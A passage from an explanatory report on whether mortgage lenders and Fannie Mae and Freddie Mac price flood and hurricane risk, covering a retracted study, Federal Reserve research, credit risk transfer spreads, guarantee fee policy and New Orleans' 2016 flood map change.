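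This error is serious, but it is an unlikely source of a false result, because including comparisons in which nothing should happen normally dilutes an effect. Rounding, the other problem, could more easily create one. Federal loan records round amounts to the nearest $1,000, while the limits are exact. In 2005 the standard limit was $359,650, so a loan of exactly that amount appears in the records as $360,000 and looks like a jumbo loan, one above the limit. The problem disappeared in 2006, when the limit rose to $417,000, a multiple of $1,000. Loans within the limit therefore seemed to become more common between 2005 and 2006, just after five hurricanes.

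Even so, the rounding changed nationwide in 2006, and the original study compared damaged and undamaged places in the same year. The jump should therefore mostly cancel out, unless loans at exactly the limit were more common in the damaged places. The critics' best evidence comes from testing the errors directly. LaCour-Little and colleagues report that correcting either error made the effect statistically insignificant, and that deliberately putting both into their own version gave significant results similar to the original ones.

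The critics also doubted that the study had compared the right places. If lenders learn from a hurricane that low ground near water is riskier than they thought, they may apply that lesson in places the hurricane missed. This objection is fair, but it works against the critics' own conclusion, because if lenders in the comparison areas were reacting too, the test would tend to miss a real effect.

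### The reply

Ouazad and Kahn (2023), in *Mortgage Securitization Dynamics in the Aftermath of Natural Disasters*, answered that the critics' data had worse problems. The critics' file had no loans for Hurricanes Charley and Dennis, while the original had 7,108. It also gave the wrong year for many other loans. Katrina struck in 2005, but the file dated 29.5% of its Katrina loans to 2004, 2008 or 2012. The wrong dates were most common just below the loan limit, where errors matter most.

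The reply doesn't mention a likely innocent explanation for some of these wrong dates. The file lists 281 loans under Katrina with a 2012 date in the first year after the storm, then 238 and 303 in the next two years. It lists the same numbers under Isaac, which hit Louisiana in 2012. Most likely both hurricanes hit the same neighborhoods, and the file counts the loans there under both names. That would still be a fault, because a loan can't be both one year and eight years after the same hurricane, but it would be a more ordinary fault than random miscoding. It also doesn't explain the missing hurricanes.

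The reply argued that rounding causes errors in both directions. In Clay County, Florida, with a limit of $424,100, a loan of $424,300 is too big to sell but is recorded as $424,000, just under the limit. In Collier County, in a year when the limit was $450,800, a loan of $450,700 is small enough to sell but is recorded as $451,000, over the limit. In a simulation, the original method misclassified 0.6% of loans in Clay County and the critics' method 1.4%. In Collier County, both misclassified 1%.

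The simulation is less conclusive than it seems. Ouazad and Kahn quote the critics as rounding the limit "to the nearest $1000", which would turn $424,100 into $424,000, but the simulation rounds it up to $425,000. Unless the critics' code also rounds up, the simulation tested a rule they hadn't proposed. The errors also cancel only if borrowers are spread fairly evenly around the limit. If many people borrow the exact maximum, as they have good reason to, a limit like $359,650 causes all of them to be misclassified in the same direction.

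The stronger part of the reply is its new estimates. Ouazad and Kahn put the critics' own county limits into their original analysis and still found that the gap in approvals widened by about 6 percentage points in the third year after a hurricane, and the gap in securitization by about 12 points in the fourth. They then varied the bandwidth, which sets how close to the limit a loan must be to count heavily, from 2% to 20%. For a limit of $417,000, that is a range of about $8,000 to $83,000. The results held throughout. Rounding can misplace only loans within $500 of the limit, so it would have to misplace many loans in that narrow band to produce an effect at the 20% bandwidth.

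But even if the new estimates are correct, they don't quite show lenders shifting large amounts of flood risk to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The gap can widen because lenders sell more loans below the limit or because they sell fewer above it, and Ouazad and Kahn's figures point mostly to the second. After a hurricane, approvals of jumbo loans fell by up to 7 points and private securitization of them by up to 10. Subtracting these declines from the widening of the gap implies that approvals below the limit hardly changed and that the share of those loans that lenders sold rose by perhaps 2 points. (This is rough, because the peaks may fall in different years.) The hurricanes seem to have made lenders and private investors wary of loans that Fannie Mae couldn't buy, while business below the limit changed little. Fannie Mae would still bear risk that others had declined, but not because lenders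 rushed to sell flood-prone loans after disasters.

### The retraction

The *Review of Financial Studies*, which had published the original article by Ouazad and Kahn, published the critique in June 2024. In November the journal added an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that an article may be unreliable (The Review of Financial Studies, 2024). It retracted the article in 2025.

The journal had milder options than retraction, including a correction and a replacement article, at least under the policy in The Review of Financial Studies' *Comments and Retractions* (2025). Investigations are confidential under the same policy. The catalogue record of the retraction gives no reason, so citing the retraction as a ruling on rounding or on county limits would be a mistake. In August 2026, the working paper's online listing had a note in place of the abstract saying that Ouazad and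 Kahn were revising the paper and planned to post a new version soon.

The original article's estimates can no longer be cited as findings, but whether any effect survives is still in dispute. LaCour-Little, Pavlov and Wachter (2024) say in their published critique that there is no evidence of one, but that their results don't call the value of the test itself into question. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, and the first version of their critique recommended continued monitoring. Exact loan amounts would settle the dispute about rounding. Private companies sell them, and some Federal Reserve economists can use restricted federal records, which have more precise amounts than the public ones.

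### Thirteen million applications, house by house

Blickle, Perry and Santos (2024), three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used those restricted records for a different purpose in *Do Mortgage Lenders Respond to Flood Risk?* (revised August 2025). The records include each house's address, so the economists could look up its flood risk directly, without relying on a hurricane or a loan limit.

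The risk estimates come from CoreLogic, a property data company, which calculates the average yearly flood damage to a building as a share of the cost of rebuilding it. A house with a rebuilding cost of $300,000 and expected damage of $600 a year scores 0.2%. The mapped flood zone excludes 36% of the riskiest 1% of properties in the country and nearly half of the riskiest 5%. In 2021 lenders made over $66 billion of mortgages inside the zone and over $205 billion on houses outside it that had what the economists call significant flood risk.

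The $205 billion depends on a broad definition of "significant". Blickle and colleagues call a house "un-mapped" if it lies outside both the 1% and the 0.2% areas on FEMA's map and its expected damage is above the median for houses with any flood risk. About 94% of houses inside the mapped flood zone also exceed that median. A house just above it is therefore safer than nearly every house in the zone, and the $205 billion must include many such houses. The figure for the riskiest 1% is better evidence that the map misses houses in serious danger.

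The main analysis covers 13.7 million applications from 2018 to 2021, all for loans small enough to sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, on houses outside both flood areas. No borrower had to buy flood insurance, and lenders had no warning from an official map. The economists compared houses in their "un-mapped" group with houses that have no flood risk, first among similar borrowers across the country and then, more strictly, within the same neighborhood and lender.

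| Difference for flood-prone houses | Similar borrowers nationwide | Same neighborhood and lender |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lender makes the loan | −0.95 points | −0.20 points |
| Interest rate | +0.020 points | +0.002 points |
| Lender's valuation of the house | +3.1% | −3.2% |
| Chance that the lender sells the loan | +1.19 points | +0.11 points |

Most of the differences shrink by about four fifths or more in the strict comparison. Blickle and colleagues suggest that lenders manage flood risk by neighborhood, so comparing houses within a neighborhood hides most of what lenders do. They may be right, but flood-prone neighborhoods may also differ from others in ways unrelated to flooding, in which case the strict comparison removes the effects of those differences along with the effects of flood risk.

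The valuations follow a different pattern. Across the country, flood-prone houses are valued higher, presumably because many are near a beach or a river, but within a neighborhood they are valued 3.2% lower. If a lender will lend 80% of its own valuation, a 3.2% lower valuation on a $300,000 house cuts the largest loan by $7,680, and the buyer has to make up the difference. An appraiser who visits the house can see whether there is a creek behind it. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or age of the house, though, so if cheaper houses tend to be on lower ground, some of the 3.2% isn't due to flood risk.

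All of this is only indirect evidence of what lenders know, because the economists couldn't see what flood information any lender had and assumed that lenders could get data like CoreLogic's. With nearly 12 million loans in the sales figures, even a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can be statistically significant. Lenders as a group probably know something about flood risk outside the zone, but they don't act on it much.

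The extra interest is small. On the average loan of $242,000, 0.02 points comes to $48 a year, and 0.002 points to $5. But a lender's expected loss is also much smaller than the owner's. In the example of the couple with a $320,000 mortgage, a flood that led to a default would cost the holder of the loan about $30,000 plus expenses. With a 0.9% yearly chance of a flood, and supposing that one flooded household in five defaults, the expected loss is 0.009 × 0.2 × $30,000, or $54 a year. That is 0.017 points on the loan, close to the larger estimate. When the lender sells the loan, however, the extra interest goes to the lender or the bondholders, while Fannie Mae takes on the risk for its usual fee.

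### Who lends and who sells

Averages hide large differences between lenders. Blickle and colleagues separated out the biggest banking groups (JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and a few others), local banks that do at least 40% of their lending in one county, and non-banks, which are mortgage companies that are neither banks nor credit unions. Adding up their estimates gives the following differences between flood-prone houses outside the zone and houses with no flood risk, in percentage points:

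| Lender | Makes the loan (same neighborhood and lender) | Sells the loan (similar borrowers nationwide) | Sells the loan (same neighborhood and lender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | −0.58 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Regional banks | −0.33 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Local banks | −0.06 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| Non-banks | −0.13 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

Large banks turn down the most flood-prone loans and, if anything, sell a smaller share of the ones they make. A lender would do this if it screened for flood risk because it expected to keep the loans. Local banks and non-banks lend almost as freely on flood-prone houses as on others. They also sell more of those loans in the nationwide comparison, but in the strict comparison only non-banks clearly differ from regional banks.

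The paper's abstract says that large banks also charge more for flood-prone houses, but the detailed results are less clear. Large banks' interest rates respond least to flood risk, and no two types of lender differ by more than 0.03 points. Large banks mark down valuations the most, by 4.4% compared with 3% for non-banks. On this evidence, large banks control flood risk mainly by refusing loans and lending less against each house, and hardly at all through the interest rate.

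Blickle and colleagues found that lenders were much less reluctant to make jumbo loans on flood-prone houses than to make smaller ones. This doesn't fit the idea that lenders relax when they can sell a loan, since they should then be most careful with jumbo loans, which Fannie Mae can't buy. They attribute the result to jumbo borrowers being richer and able to cope with a flood. That is plausible, and it is a good reason to be cautious about any test that treats loans above and below the loan limit as otherwise the same.

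Lenders sold public agencies 52% of the value of their mortgages on "un-mapped" houses, the same share as for houses with little or no flood risk. The economists conclude that they see no large-scale shift of flood risk onto Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the equal shares support this. The agencies hold a lot of flood risk, but not because of adverse selection, since they received good and bad loans in proportion.

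The share of flood-prone loans that lenders sell could still rise even if no lender changed which loans it sells. Non-banks sell about 93% of their loans on "un-mapped" houses, and banks sell 63%. For safe houses the figures are 92% and 65%, so non-banks sell nearly everything regardless of flood risk. But when a large bank turns down a borrower near a creek and a non-bank makes the loan instead, the loan is much more likely to be sold. Between 2012 and 2023, non-banks' share of all mortgage lending rose from 47.8% to 61.6%. If their share of loans on flood-prone houses rose in the same way and the selling rates stayed fixed, the share of those loans that lenders sell would rise from 77% to 81%. Blickle and colleagues think large banks' caution about flood risk helped non-banks grow, though other economists attribute the growth to lighter regulation and better technology.

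### What lenders do when they keep the loss

If lenders ignore some flood risk because they can sell it, they should take that risk into account when they can't sell it. The economist Parinitha Sastry studied this in Florida, inside the mapped flood zone, where federal flood insurance covers at most $250,000 and can leave part of a loan unprotected. On a $360,000 loan, up to $110,000 is unprotected. If the lender requires an additional $50,000 down payment, the loan shrinks to $310,000 and the unprotected part to at most $60,000.

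According to Ouazad and Kahn's account of the work, lenders did ask for larger down payments, but the change was statistically significant only for loans they kept or sold to private investors, not for loans that went to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Lending in the flood zone also shifted toward wealthier borrowers with better credit, until borrowers inside the zone fell behind on their payments about as often as those outside. Lenders thus used down payments and their choice of borrowers to manage the risk that insurance didn't cover, and the burden fell on households they turned away or asked for more cash.

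This is probably the best evidence that being able to sell a loan makes a lender less careful, but it has a common statistical weakness. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are nearly the same size, for example because one group has fewer loans. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing.

Ouazad and Kahn also cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that lenders charge more for mortgages in places exposed to sea level rise, and that the extra charge is significantly higher for jumbo loans. This agrees with Sastry but fits poorly with the New York Fed's jumbo result. The two studies look at different hazards and different lender responses, and a lender can be willing to make a jumbo loan and still charge for the risk. Still, the results disagree enough that the argument should not rest on either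 one alone.

Borrowers may be doing some of the sorting. A buyer who doubts that a house will still be worth much in 20 years has reason to make a small down payment, because the lender then takes more of the loss if the house loses value. Bakkensen and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Ouazad and Kahn describe, found that buyers in places exposed to sea level rise borrow more against their houses. The effect was stronger for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy. In loan records, this would look much like lenders passing on flood risk, even though it was the buyers who had the inside knowledge.

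### Florida lenders and local banks

Florida home buyers seem to have reacted to coastal flood risk before lenders did. Benjamin Keys and Philip Mulder studied house sales in the state and found buyers backing away from exposed coastal markets after 2013. Blickle and colleagues report that Keys and Mulder also found no meaningful change in the share of loans that lenders securitized in flood-exposed parts of Florida between 2013 and 2018. If lenders had been worried about the coast and selling off more of their loans there, that share should have risen.

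Keenan and Bradt, however, found in a 2020 study of the Southeast Atlantic and Gulf coasts that local lenders were moving mortgages in high-risk coastal areas off their books. They took this as a sign that local lenders knew the risks better than large lenders with loans across the country. Bradt told Harvard Magazine, in *Risky Lending in Flood Zones*, that the effect on which loans lenders accepted was small and that the big difference came after they had made the loan.

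Bradt also pointed out that it is unsurprising for a local bank to securitize its mortgages. A bank with most of its loans in one coastal county could fail after a single storm, so a prudent manager would sell some of them with or without special knowledge of the flood risk. The New York Fed figures fit this reading. Local banks sold 2.3 points more of their flood-prone loans in the nationwide comparison, but within a neighborhood they didn't single out loans on flood-prone houses. They seem to have been reducing their exposure to the whole area, including its safer houses. Keys and Mulder's result is compatible with that if local banks make only a small part of Florida's mortgages, because a change in what they sell would then barely change the total.

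## What investors charged for hurricane risk after Harvey and Irma

The guarantee fee doesn't vary with flood risk, so it can't be used to measure the price of that risk. Investors who buy credit risk transfers set their own price. In 2017, Hurricanes Harvey and Irma hit places where many of the underlying mortgages were. Three economists used the change in the investors' price to estimate what the guarantee fee would be if the market set it county by county. They concluded that the fee would be 70% higher in the counties most exposed to hurricanes than inland. The direction of that result is plausible, but its size depends heavily on the model that turns bond prices into fees.

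### Who takes the first loss

Each credit risk transfer is tied to a reference pool, a group of mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has already guaranteed. Investors pay for the bonds at the start and gradually get their money back, minus any default losses they bear.

The bonds come in layers called tranches, and each loss comes out of the lowest layer that still has money in it. Gete, Tsouderou and Wachter (2024), in *Climate risk in mortgage markets*, report that the senior tranche usually makes up 94.5% to 96% of the pool, the mezzanine tranches 3.5% to 4%, and the junior tranches 0.5% to 1.5%. An invented pool of $20 billion could look like this:

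| Tranche | Share of pool | Size | Losses it absorbs | Main holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 95.5% | $19.1bn | Everything above $900m | Fannie Mae |
| Mezzanine | 3.5% | $700m | From $200m to $900m | Investors |
| Junior | 1% | $200m | The first $200m | Investors |

If defaults cost this pool $100 million, or 0.5% of the mortgages' value, the holders of the junior tranche lose half their money and the other tranches lose nothing. Investors want a lot of interest for taking that risk. Around the time of the hurricanes, junior bonds yielded about 7 percentage points more than Libor, then a standard interest rate for lending between banks. This difference is called the spread.

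Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep the whole senior tranche, but the pools contain mortgages from every state, so losses from one hurricane are very unlikely to reach it. The senior tranche therefore gives them little reason to worry about a few thousand flood-prone loans. They also keep a slice of every tranche they sell, so that they have a stake in the quality of the loans. If Fannie Mae keeps 5% of each tranche in the invented pool, it bears $5 million of the $100 million loss. In the early deals, the two companies also kept a separate first-loss tranche below the junior one. Whoever holds that tranche pays for every bad loan, so the companies' incentive weakened when they began selling it to investors in 2016.

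However careful the retained slice makes Fannie Mae, it does nothing to the incentives of the lender that approved the mortgage and sold it.

By the middle of 2017, these securities gave the two companies some protection on about $1.3 trillion of mortgages. The market is still active. Freddie Mac (2025) reported almost $5.1 billion of credit risk transfers that year, including insurance deals, covering $163 billion of mortgages. That is about 3% of the loans' value, so the protection covers the early losses and leaves Freddie Mac to bear the further losses in a catastrophe.

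### The price after two storms

Hurricane Harvey reached Houston in late August 2017, and Irma reached southern Florida about two weeks later. Harvey did roughly $125 billion of damage and Irma roughly $77 billion. The market for credit risk transfers was four years old and had never been through a credit shock. Within days, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published the share of each pool's unpaid balance that was in the disaster areas. The share ranged from 1.8% to 2.6% for Fannie Mae's pools and from 3.6% to 9.6% for Freddie Mac's.

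Gete and colleagues collected daily yields for 163 bonds, of which 38 were junior and 125 mezzanine. They tested whether spreads rose more after the storms on bonds with more mortgages in the disaster areas. In the main comparison, each extra percentage point of exposure added 0.064 points to the spread on junior bonds. The spread on the most exposed bond therefore rose by 0.5 points more than the spread on the least exposed one.

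The study's best-known figure is a 13% rise in the spread on the most exposed junior bonds, an increase of 0.90 points on a pre-storm average of 6.85 points. About 0.61 points of that increase was associated with exposure. The other 0.29 points affected every junior bond, so some of it may have come from unrelated news that September. Mezzanine spreads rose by only 0.12 points, with no clear link to exposure.

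The comparison is weakened because the least exposed quarter of the junior bonds all came from Fannie Mae and the most exposed quarter all came from Freddie Mac, and the two companies treated storm damage differently. Fannie Mae could not charge investors for a default until 20 months after the borrower first got disaster relief. A small number of Freddie Mac's early securities did not have that wait, according to National Mortgage News' *Investors seek change to Freddie CRT policy in storms' wake*, and some of Freddie Mac's bonds may have fallen for that reason. But Gete and colleagues also looked separately at the bonds Freddie Mac had issued in 2017 and found that the more exposed ones again reacted more.

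The reaction was also about the right size. Fitch, a credit rating agency, reported that about 3% of borrowers affected by Hurricane Katrina in 2005 were still more than 180 days behind after the initial wave of missed payments. If 3% of borrowers in the disaster areas defaulted in a pool with 9.6% exposure, and each default cost 40% of the loan, the pool would lose about 0.12% of its value. A junior tranche making up 1% of the pool would lose 12%. An extra 0.9 percentage points of yield a year adds up to 9% over ten years. Investors seem to have charged for the risk of something like another Katrina, which was a reasonable fear at the time.

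They also tried to get rid of the risk. The Association of Mortgage Investors asked Freddie Mac to apply the 20-month wait to all its deals. This would have helped investors a lot because most troubled borrowers recover or pay off their loans within 18 months, according to Fitch. In October the association asked both companies and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to remove natural catastrophe risk from the securities altogether.

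Most of the losses investors feared did not occur. *Harvey's Impact on Credit Risk Transfer* (IHS Markit, 2017) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suspended foreclosures in eligible disaster areas, and that Fannie Mae's guidelines allowed the companies that collect mortgage payments to let borrowers pause them for six months, and some for another six. Most of the late loans never reached foreclosure, and spreads returned to their earlier levels in two or three months. The rise in spreads therefore shows how much extra return investors demanded before they knew how much help borrowers would get.

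### From a bond spread to a guarantee fee

That is a price for hurricanes that have already happened. A guarantee fee has to cover hurricanes that may happen over the life of a loan, so Gete and colleagues needed two more steps to get from that price to a fee.

First, they estimated how many defaults a storm causes, using about 266,000 Freddie Mac mortgages from 1999 to 2019. After a hurricane or tropical storm in the county, the chance that a borrower missed six payments in a row rose by 0.09 percentage points that year, 0.27 the next year and 0.26 the year after. These increases total 0.62 points, compared with a normal yearly rate of about 0.7%. For the pricing, they re-estimated the total using only data up to 2016, which investors could have had when Harvey struck, and got 0.79 points.

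Second, they modeled a lender that just breaks even. Its mortgage rate has to cover its cost of borrowing money (2.21%), its operating costs (1.07%) and its expected losses from default. The part that covers default losses is the market-implied guarantee fee. In counties with 0.8 storms a year, the highest frequency in the data, the model gives a mortgage rate of 4.238%. Subtracting the borrowing and operating costs leaves a guarantee fee of 0.958%, or 95.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

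The actual fee on 30-year fixed-rate loans in 2017 averaged 59 basis points. On a $300,000 loan, the differences come to this in the first year:

| Storms per year | Yearly chance of default | Market-implied fee (basis points) | Actual fee compared with the market-implied fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most inland counties) | 0.72% | 56.5 | $75 too high |
| 0.2 | 0.82% | 64.5 | $165 too low |
| 0.5 | 0.99% | 78.5 | $585 too low |
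| 0.8 (most exposed counties) | 1.21% | 95.8 | $1,104 too low |

The gap in the bottom row is 36.8 basis points, so a borrower there gets a discount of about $1,100 a year. Many inland borrowers each pay slightly more to fund it. The top and bottom rows differ by 39 basis points, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charged borrowers with the lowest credit scores only 28 basis points more than those with the highest in the same year.

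### How much of the $1,100 to believe

The model simplifies a lot. Every loan lasts ten years and starts at 80% of the house's value. Houses don't lose value over time, the chance of default is the same every year, and nobody borrows less or moves away when rates rise. Gete and colleagues also assume that investors expected some insurance payouts and government aid. If investors expected none, the fees should be higher. If investors were new to big hurricanes and underestimated the aid, the fees are too high, and Gete and colleagues accept that their figures would then be an upper bound.

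The model's most important assumption is how much a lender loses on each default. In every row of the table, the fee is close to 0.79 times the chance of default, which implies that the lender loses about 80% of the loan when a borrower defaults. Gete and colleagues put the loss at 83% of the original loan and acknowledge that other research finds about 40% of the outstanding balance. They have a decent reason for using the higher number, since investors dislike risk and charge more than the loss they expect. But at 40%, the fee difference between inland counties and the most exposed ones would shrink to about 20 basis points, or $590 a year.

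The article is inconsistent about how much the model should raise the mortgage rate after a hurricane. The text gives 0.064 points, which matches the estimate from the junior bonds, but the table of model settings gives 0.64, and the published fees fit only the larger number. With 0.064, the difference between inland and the most exposed counties would be about 4 basis points, or $120 a year. That would mean lenders lose just 8% of the loan on each default, which is too low to be credible. About 20 basis points looks like a better guess than either 4 or 39.

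The loss rate affects whether the risk is unpriced at all. At a 40% loss, expected defaults in the most exposed counties would cost about 48 basis points, less than the 59 that borrowers paid. But the fee also has to cover Fannie Mae's staff and capital, and Fannie Mae pays 10 basis points of it to the Treasury under a 2011 law, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025). So the fee may or may not be too low on the coast. It is much safer to say that coastal borrowers pay too little relative to inland ones, because that holds at any loss rate.

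The study also measures hurricane risk, including wind, at the county level. It can't distinguish a house in the mapped flood zone from one just outside it, and it treats a county without hurricanes as safe. First Street's model shows much of the unmapped flood risk inland, so some borrowers in the top row of the table probably have serious flood risk that the study doesn't account for.

### Why everyone pays the same

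Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac know a good deal about this risk, as their disaster-area figures and Fannie Mae's annual filing show. The risk still goes unpriced because a policy keeps the guarantee fee the same everywhere, so even a perfect flood map wouldn't change anyone's fee.

The main argument for the policy is affordability. Gete and colleagues found that counties with more hurricanes tend to have lower pay, cheaper houses and more unemployment, so fees based on risk would fall most heavily on poorer places. The Daily Climate's *Mortgage giants face growing climate risk with little protective action*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, attributes the lack of action to this worry about low-income owners. Congress chartered Fannie Mae to promote access to mortgage credit, and FHFA's *2026-2028 Enterprise Housing Goals* (2025) sets both companies a target for lending in low-income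 areas. Higher fees in those areas could make the target harder to meet. Lenders might also avoid a district altogether once it has a reputation for high fees.

Another argument for the uniform fee is that it works as a kind of insurance between regions. A household in Kansas helps pay for hurricanes in Louisiana, and households in Louisiana help when Kansas has a recession. Gete and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hurst and colleagues, which found that sharing risk across regions makes people better off overall. Pedro Gete, writing for IE University, adds that government guarantees steady the economy, and that without them mortgage credit would have cost 21% more in the first quarter of the COVID-19 crisis. This is a good argument for having a guarantee but a weaker one for charging the same fee everywhere, because a fee based on long-run hurricane risk wouldn't have to jump in a crisis.

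The case against uniform fees is that they make dangerous places cheaper to live in than they should be. Gete argues that buyers can enjoy the coast at the same mortgage cost as a safer region, with no signal about the hurricane risk. A 2019 opinion article in Carrier Management, by the researchers behind the retracted study of lending after 15 disasters, called for higher guarantee fees on flood-prone properties, rising as forecasts get worse. It also argued that the guarantee was becoming a substitute for flood insurance. The retraction weakens their evidence that lenders sell more loans after disasters, but the argument about fees does not depend on that evidence.

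The uniform fee is also a clumsy way to help poor households. The discount grows with the loan, so a discount of $1,100 on a $300,000 mortgage would be $2,200 on a $600,000 one, and renters get nothing directly. Charging for the risk and giving poorer borrowers a separate rebate would cost less and reach the right people. But a sudden change would punish people who bought homes in exposed places under the old rules. Gete and colleagues point out that higher mortgage rates could also push down house prices, which could cause more defaults. There is therefore a strong case for phasing in any new fee slowly.

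### What the regulator has decided since 2025

The government controls both companies through FHFA. Since March 2025, FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, has also chaired Fannie Mae's board, whose members owe their duties only to FHFA. Probably only he or Congress could add flood risk to the guarantee fee.

Pulte moved the other way on March 25, 2025, when he rescinded FHFA's *Climate-Related Risk Management* (2024) in a batch of orders posted on X, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. The bulletin, issued in May 2024 under the previous administration, had told the companies to measure their exposure to floods, hurricanes and wildfires, test it against future scenarios and plan how to reduce it. It warned that disasters could damage the houses behind the loans and lead to more foreclosures, but this guidance didn't set a fee for the risk. Americans for Financial Reform's *Housing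 Agency's Disregard for Growing Climate Risk* (2025) objected that ignoring the risk would eventually make housing less affordable. The companies can still study floods, but the rescission removed a specific instruction to do so.

In September 2025 FHFA left an international network of central banks and regulators working on climate risk. Its *U.S. Federal Housing Completes Withdrawal from International "Greening the Financial System" Network* (2025) quotes Pulte blaming the Biden administration for "politicized nonsense" that raised housing costs. In October the main bank regulators withdrew their own climate principles for large banks, arguing in OCC's *Agencies Announce Withdrawal of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (2025) that existing rules already require banks to manage all their risks. The rules do formally require this, but banks can neglect a general duty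 more easily than a specific one.

The companies then relaxed some insurance requirements in March 2026. They now accept policies that pay only the depreciated value of a damaged roof, and they dropped a 2024 requirement for lenders to document that coverage would pay for rebuilding, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac revise homeowners insurance and condominium requirements* (2026). These rules cover ordinary homeowners insurance, not the flood insurance required in the mapped flood zone, but they still affect who pays after a hurricane. If a storm destroys a roof that costs $20,000 to replace and has lost half its value through age, the cheaper policy pays at most $10,000 and the owner pays the rest.

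The argument for the change was again affordability. Forty-five House Republicans had signed a letter asking for the cheaper policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Will Again Accept Actual Cash Value Home Insurance* (2026). FHFA's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Remove Certain Homeowners Insurance Requirements* (2026) promised lower monthly payments and said that full roof coverage had become hard to find in many states. Both points are fair, since a rule that requires unavailable insurance can stop people from buying a house. But the guarantee fee doesn't rise when a borrower chooses the weaker policy, so Fannie Mae isn't paid for the added risk that the owner can't afford a repair and defaults.

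Flood insurance itself has changed less. Fannie Mae's *Guide Update 26-16* (July 2026) clarified the largest deductible the company allows on private flood policies for apartment buildings.

Guarantee fees may change soon too. In August, Sinnock (2026) reported in *Pulte nears LLPA fee tweaks as GSE margin shifts loom* that the agency was looking at selected fees on the mortgages that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. LLPAs, or loan-level price adjustments, are extra charges based on loan features such as the credit score and the size of the down payment. A charge for flood risk would fit easily among them.

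## New Orleans: what banks did when the flood map shrank

Fannie Mae's fee doesn't depend on flood risk, but the bank that makes a loan can still charge a higher interest rate or require a bigger down payment. In 2016 FEMA took about half the homes in New Orleans out of the mapped flood zone, and two economists at the Federal Reserve Board used the change to study how banks reacted. The largest banks charged about 6 basis points more on the homes that had left the zone and lent slightly less against them. Both differences disappeared within two years. Some banks apparently thought a house could become a worse risk after it left the flood zone, though the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the higher rates.

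### How half the city left the zone

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal government paid for a $14.5 billion flood protection system in and around the city, completed by 2013. The flood insurance maps in force dated from 1984, according to Biz New Orleans' *New Maps Say New Orleans Is Much Less Vulnerable To Floods*. FEMA had issued preliminary new maps in 2009, but the city rejected them.

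The City of New Orleans' March 2016 press release, *FEMA RELEASES FINALIZED FLOOD MAPS FOR NEW ORLEANS*, describes the city's dispute with FEMA. The city appealed in 2013, arguing that FEMA's flood heights didn't match the ground and that FEMA had overlooked some raised railroad tracks. FEMA issued revised maps in 2014. The city appealed again because these maps wrongly put the Algiers Point area in the flood zone and left out recent drainage work. It won that appeal in November 2015, and the final maps took effect at the end of September 2016.

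Jared Munster, the city's director of safety and permits, had lobbied for the change for seven years. In Connecticut Public's *New Maps Label Much Of New Orleans Out Of Flood Hazard Area* (2016), he called it a great victory and urged residents to keep their flood insurance. He said people needed to understand that they weren't safe "just because a piece of paper says you're going to be safe."

Arseneau and Kara (2025), in *Do Banks Price Flood Risk in Mortgage Origination*, located every home in the city on both maps:

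| | In the zone after the change | Outside the zone after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **In the zone before** | 15,263 | 59,436 |
| **Outside the zone before** | 823 | 44,051 |

The share of the city's homes in the flood zone fell from 62% to 13%. In some places the new boundary ran down the middle of a street, so owners on one side still had to buy flood insurance and those on the other did not, although their flood risk was practically the same.

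A smaller zone was reasonable in principle, since the new levees and pumps had made the city safer. Andy Horowitz, a historian at Tulane University, found that the insurance requirement had ended even in places where Katrina left 10 to 12 feet of water, though that flooding happened before the new levees and is weak evidence about the risk in 2016. Ivan Maddox, an engineer at the risk analysis firm Intermap, said it was "crazy" to suggest that New Orleans had anything less than high flood risk. Maddox makes flood maps for private insurers, so he has a commercial interest in finding fault with FEMA's. But Arseneau and Kara report that First Street scores the overwhelming majority of properties in the city 8 or 9 out of 10, which supports his view.

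The city of Central, near Baton Rouge, also spent years lobbying for a more favorable map and got one in the summer of 2016. Many residents dropped their insurance, and a few weeks later heavy rain flooded most of the city.

### Six basis points

Removing a home from the flood zone could raise or lower a lender's risk. If FEMA was right, the house was less likely to flood than people had thought. But the owner could now cancel the flood insurance, leaving no insurer to pay for repairs if a flood damaged the lender's collateral.

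To find out which effect was stronger, Arseneau and Kara used confidential records of mortgages that 22 large banks made in New Orleans from 2014 to 2019. They compared 4,697 loans on homes that FEMA removed from the zone with 1,366 on homes that stayed in it. They compared homes within the same neighborhood and adjusted for the bank, the borrower's credit score, the loan size and several other features.

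Before 2016 the two groups paid the same interest rate, within the margin of error. In 2016 borrowers buying or refinancing the removed homes paid about 6 basis points more, roughly what a bank would add for a credit score 30 points lower. The gap was smaller in 2017 and no longer statistically significant in the strictest version of the analysis. The loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value) was also 1.7 percentage points lower on removed homes in 2016. For the average removed home, that meant a down payment about $6,600 larger.

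One of the city's reasons for lobbying was to save homeowners money, and Arseneau and Kara estimate that banks took back about a quarter of the saving. Federal flood insurance in the city cost about $650 a year. On the average loan of $282,000, an extra 6 basis points comes to $169 in the first year, or 26% of the premium. But the extra interest shrinks as the borrower pays off the loan. Over a full 30 years it adds up to about $3,600, which is 18% of the $19,500 in premiums. (The larger down payment doesn't go to the bank in the same sense, because the money becomes the buyer's equity.)

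Owners who kept their insurance saved less because they still paid a premium, though a lower one. Associated Press (2016) gave an estimate of about $500 a year for a $250,000 property. These owners also paid the banks' higher rate, even though their loans had not become riskier.

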